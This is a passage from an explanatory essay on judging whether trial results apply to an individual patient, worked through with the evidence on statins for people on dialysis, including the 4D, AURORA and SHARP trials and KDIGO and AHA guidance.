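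Waiting is worth considering when a trial is already under way. Suppose the result will arrive in a year, and waiting for it would lose a fifth of the benefit. For an operation that helps 40 people if the transfer holds and harms 10 if it doesn't, going ahead now is better than waiting only if the transfer is at least 56% likely to hold. For a daily pill whose benefits and harms build up evenly over five years, the threshold stays at 20%, because the patient can start now and stop after a fifth of the risk if the trial fails.

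*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, describes a similar choice with two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and in between do a test first, such as the kidney test for the son's mother.

### Choices between yes and no

A patient can often start with a low dose and watch for trouble. Researchers do something similar before large trials. Before the trial reported in *The effects of lowering LDL cholesterol with simvastatin plus ezetimibe*, Baigent, Landray and colleagues (2011) ran pilot studies in people with kidney disease to check that the two drugs lowered cholesterol and that patients tolerated them. Monitoring helps only if the measurement reflects the outcome that matters. In the Zambian sepsis trial, for example, blood lactate fell faster in the group where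 more people died.

It is best to choose a stopping rule before starting a treatment, because someone who has already begun can easily explain away a bad sign. *Effect of rosuvastatin on outcomes in chronic haemodialysis patients* (Fellström, Zannad and colleagues, 2005), the plan for another trial, required patients to stop the statin if a blood marker of muscle damage rose above ten times the normal limit and they had unexplained muscle pain. A rule for one person should likewise name the measurement, the limit and the date of the next check.

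For a stable condition, a patient can also alternate between the treatment and a placebo in random order, ideally without knowing which one they are taking. This works when the treatment acts quickly and wears off quickly. The comparison could show whether a statin causes someone's muscle pain, but not whether it will prevent a heart attack.

When the effect is slow or rare, joining a trial may be the best choice. The patient gets closer monitoring and perhaps the treatment, and the result helps everyone who asks the same question later. Officials deciding for thousands of people have even more reason to run a trial first.

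The son doesn't have time to do any of this, because clots can form soon after the operation. He should ask the doctors treating his mother, "Does the result from planned hip replacements apply to her, and what would change your mind?" That is more useful than asking, "Is enoxaparin better?"

### The statin question before the trials

At the start of 2004, no large trial of statins in people on dialysis had reported results. Someone on dialysis who asked about a statin then could get only advice based on evidence from people who weren't on dialysis.

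The source evidence was excellent. *Efficacy and safety of cholesterol-lowering treatment* (2005) pooled 14 trials with 90,056 participants. It was published after the first dialysis trial, but the trials it pooled were older. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, statins reduced major vascular events (heart attacks, coronary deaths, strokes and procedures to open the heart's arteries) by 21% (95% confidence interval 19% to 23%). Over about five years, 48 fewer people per thousand had such an event among those who already had heart disease, and 25 fewer per thousand among those who didn't.

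The baseline risk on dialysis was much higher. In *Rationale and design of a trial improving outcome of type 2 diabetics on hemodialysis*, Wanner, Krane and colleagues (1999) wrote that dialysis patients with type 2 diabetes had the highest cardiovascular death rate known in any group of patients. Fellström and colleagues expected 11% of the placebo group in their trial to have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death each year.

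Applying the 21% reduction to that risk gives a naive prediction of 87 events per thousand people in the first year instead of 110, or 23 fewer. Over four years, ignoring deaths from other causes, about 37% of untreated patients would have an event, compared with 31% of those on a statin.

The most important reason for doubt was that doctors already knew kidney failure shifts heart disease towards heart failure and dangerous rhythms. In the pooled trials, statins reduced coronary deaths by 19% but other vascular deaths by only 7%, and the 7% could have been chance. The expected 11% included all cardiovascular deaths, so the naive prediction applied the 21% reduction to many deaths that statins had never clearly prevented. If only half of the events were the kind statins prevent, the overall reduction would be about 10%.

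Cholesterol also seemed to relate to risk differently in people with kidney failure. *Lipid management in patients with chronic kidney disease* reports that those with very low LDL cholesterol have more major events, and that at higher levels LDL has little or no relation to deaths. This is weaker evidence against statins than it looks, because illness and poor nutrition can lower cholesterol and also cause death. Fellström and colleagues cite a study suggesting that high cholesterol predicted deaths among patients without inflammation or malnutrition.

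They also cite an observational study in which patients with kidney failure who took statins had 32% lower mortality. In the pooled trials, statins reduced deaths from all causes by only 12% per 1 mmol/L. The larger figure probably arose partly because doctors gave statins to healthier patients, so it should hardly change the estimate.

In GRADE terms, the differences in patients and in causes of death are reasons to lower the certainty for indirectness. A reasonable rating is moderate for the claim that a statin prevents some cardiovascular events on dialysis, and low for the claim that it prevents a fifth of them. The probabilities below are one way to express that judgement:

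| What carries over | Probability | Events prevented per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full 21% reduction | 25% | 23 |
| About half of it | 45% | 11 |
| No useful effect | 30% | 0 |

The average is about 11 events prevented per thousand people a year. Suppose the patient would accept the extra pill, the muscle pain and the unknown risks only if the drug prevented at least 5. In that case, starting the statin would be reasonable, although the full effect would probably not carry over. Joining one of the trials that were then enrolling patients would have been better.

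### What the three trials found

Two of the trials enrolled only people on haemodialysis, the common form of dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. *Atorvastatin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus undergoing hemodialysis* (2005) reports the first, known as 4D, and *Rosuvastatin and cardiovascular events in patients undergoing hemodialysis* (Fellström, Jardine and colleagues, 2009) reports the second, AURORA. The third, SHARP, the trial by Baigent and colleagues, enrolled 9,270 people with kidney disease, about a third of them on dialysis. All three randomly assigned patients to the treatment or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

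| | 4D | AURORA | SHARP, dialysis patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,255, all with type 2 diabetes | 2,776, aged 50 to 80 | 3,023, with no known heart attack |
| Treatment | Atorvastatin 20 mg | Rosuvastatin 10 mg | Simvastatin 20 mg and ezetimibe 10 mg |
| Typical follow-up | 4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Fall in LDL cholesterol | 42% | 43% | 0.60 mmol/L more than on placebo |
| Main outcome | Cardiac death, heart attack, stroke | Cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke | Coronary death, heart attack, stroke not caused by bleeding, procedures to open arteries |
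| Ratio of event rates (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.77 to 1.10) | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.13) per 1 mmol/L |

None of these results shows a clear benefit on dialysis, although cholesterol fell in all three trials.

In SHARP as a whole, 11.3% of the treated group and 13.4% of the placebo group had a main event, a relative reduction of 17% (95% interval 6% to 26%). Most participants were not on dialysis, and the treatment did not reduce deaths from all causes.

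4D also found that atorvastatin reduced all cardiac events combined by 18%, but about twice as many people died of a stroke on atorvastatin as on placebo. Neither finding is strong evidence, because both were only just statistically significant, the investigators had compared several outcomes, and AURORA found no effect on the separate parts of its main outcome.

The judgement of about a 10% reduction was closer to the results than the naive 21%, though still slightly too high. This only weakly supports the method, because anyone who assigns the probabilities today can already know the results. Fellström and colleagues' 2005 plan is a fairer record of what experts believed at the time. They warned against extrapolating from people with healthy kidneys to people on dialysis, and they knew the early 4D results. They still expected rosuvastatin to improve outcomes, and designed the trial to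 detect a 25% reduction.

In AURORA, the statin group had 92 events per thousand people a year and the placebo group had 95. The difference of 3 is less than the 5 the patient wanted, so the trial changes the decision. Starting a statin in 2004 would still have been reasonable on the evidence available then, and the harm from being wrong was probably small. In SHARP, the treatment caused about two extra cases of serious muscle damage per 10,000 people a year. *Effect on non-vascular outcomes of lowering LDL cholesterol* reports that 76.4% of the treated group and 76.6% of the placebo group had a serious medical problem unrelated to the blood vessels.

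### Is the effect smaller, or absent?

Baigent and colleagues argued that statins work about as well in dialysis patients as in other patients. Dialysis patients in SHARP took their tablets less regularly and started with lower cholesterol, so their LDL fell by less. After adjusting for this, the investigators found no good evidence that dialysis changed the relative effect. They recommended using the trial's overall figure, a 19% reduction for each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL. They thought 4D and AURORA had failed to detect the benefit because more than half of the main events in those trials were vascular deaths, few of which a statin could prevent.

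A larger analysis weakened that argument. Herrington, Emberson and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of renal function on the effects of LDL cholesterol lowering*, combined individual records from 28 trials, including all three dialysis trials. AURORA's investigators had often attributed an unexplained death to coronary disease if the patient had a history of it. Herrington's team had doctors reclassify the trial's deaths under stricter rules, and the share of deaths on dialysis attributed to coronary disease fell from 32% to 8%.

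For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, major vascular events fell by 22% in people with the healthiest kidneys, by 15% in people with severe kidney disease who were not on dialysis, and by 6% in people on dialysis. The 99% confidence interval for the last figure runs from a 21% reduction to an 11% increase. When the dialysis patients were excluded, the trend was no longer clear, so the effect might shrink gradually as the kidneys fail, or it might drop suddenly when dialysis begins.

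One reason to expect a smaller effect is that coronary disease caused only 27% of cardiac deaths in people on dialysis, compared with 57% in people with the healthiest kidneys. Using 27% instead of the one third assumed in the earlier calculation lowers the expected reduction in cardiac deaths from 6% to about 5%. An effect that small is easy to miss. Procedures to open the heart's arteries also fell by 22% on dialysis, close to the 25% reduction overall, though the 22% fall could be chance.

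A treatment with a smaller relative effect may still help as many people if their risk is higher to begin with. Herrington and colleagues estimate that someone about to start dialysis has roughly four times the vascular risk of someone with mildly reduced kidney function. If the relative reduction is about a quarter as large in people about to start dialysis, the treatment prevents a similar number of events per thousand people in both groups.

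But the causes of death can't fully explain the smaller effect on dialysis. Herrington and colleagues' count of major vascular events already excludes cardiac deaths from other causes, and the reduction on dialysis was still only 6%. Doctors may have misclassified some events, or diseased arteries may respond less to a statin when the kidneys have failed. The second possibility is why the causal diagram has an S node on deaths from blocked arteries. The evidence fits a much smaller effect better than an unchanged one, but it can't rule out no effect at all, in which case the statin wouldn't help despite the high baseline risk.

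### Starting a statin and continuing one

KDIGO (2013), an international group that writes guidelines on kidney disease, suggests that people on dialysis not start a statin. It grades the evidence as high quality but the recommendation as weak, because patients may reasonably disagree about a small and uncertain benefit. Patients have more reason to try the drug if they have very high LDL cholesterol, a recent heart attack or a longer life expectancy, and less if they already take many pills.

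KDIGO suggests that people already taking a statin when they begin dialysis continue it, but grades the evidence as low quality. The trials didn't test stopping, and AURORA excluded anyone who had taken a statin in the previous six months. KDIGO relies partly on 2,141 people in SHARP who began dialysis during the trial. The investigators counted them with the patients who were not on dialysis at the start. That group benefited overall, but some of the benefit may have come before dialysis began, so the advice to continue also relies on evidence from a similar but different case. A trial that randomly assigned people on dialysis to continue or stop their statin would test the advice directly.

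The American Heart Association replaced its 2018 cholesterol guideline with the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* in March 2026. It advises that continuing a statin may be reasonable for people on long-term haemodialysis, depending on their expected survival and other illnesses. An AI model that reduces this advice to "statins don't work on dialysis" could lead someone to stop a drug that may be reasonable to continue.

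Low-stakes advice needs much less checking. If a trial in office workers found that a short walk after lunch made them less sleepy, a healthy night-shift nurse could try a walk during her break for two weeks and stop if it didn't help. The walk takes little effort and carries little risk, and she would soon notice any benefit, so even a small chance that the result applies to her is enough to justify trying it.
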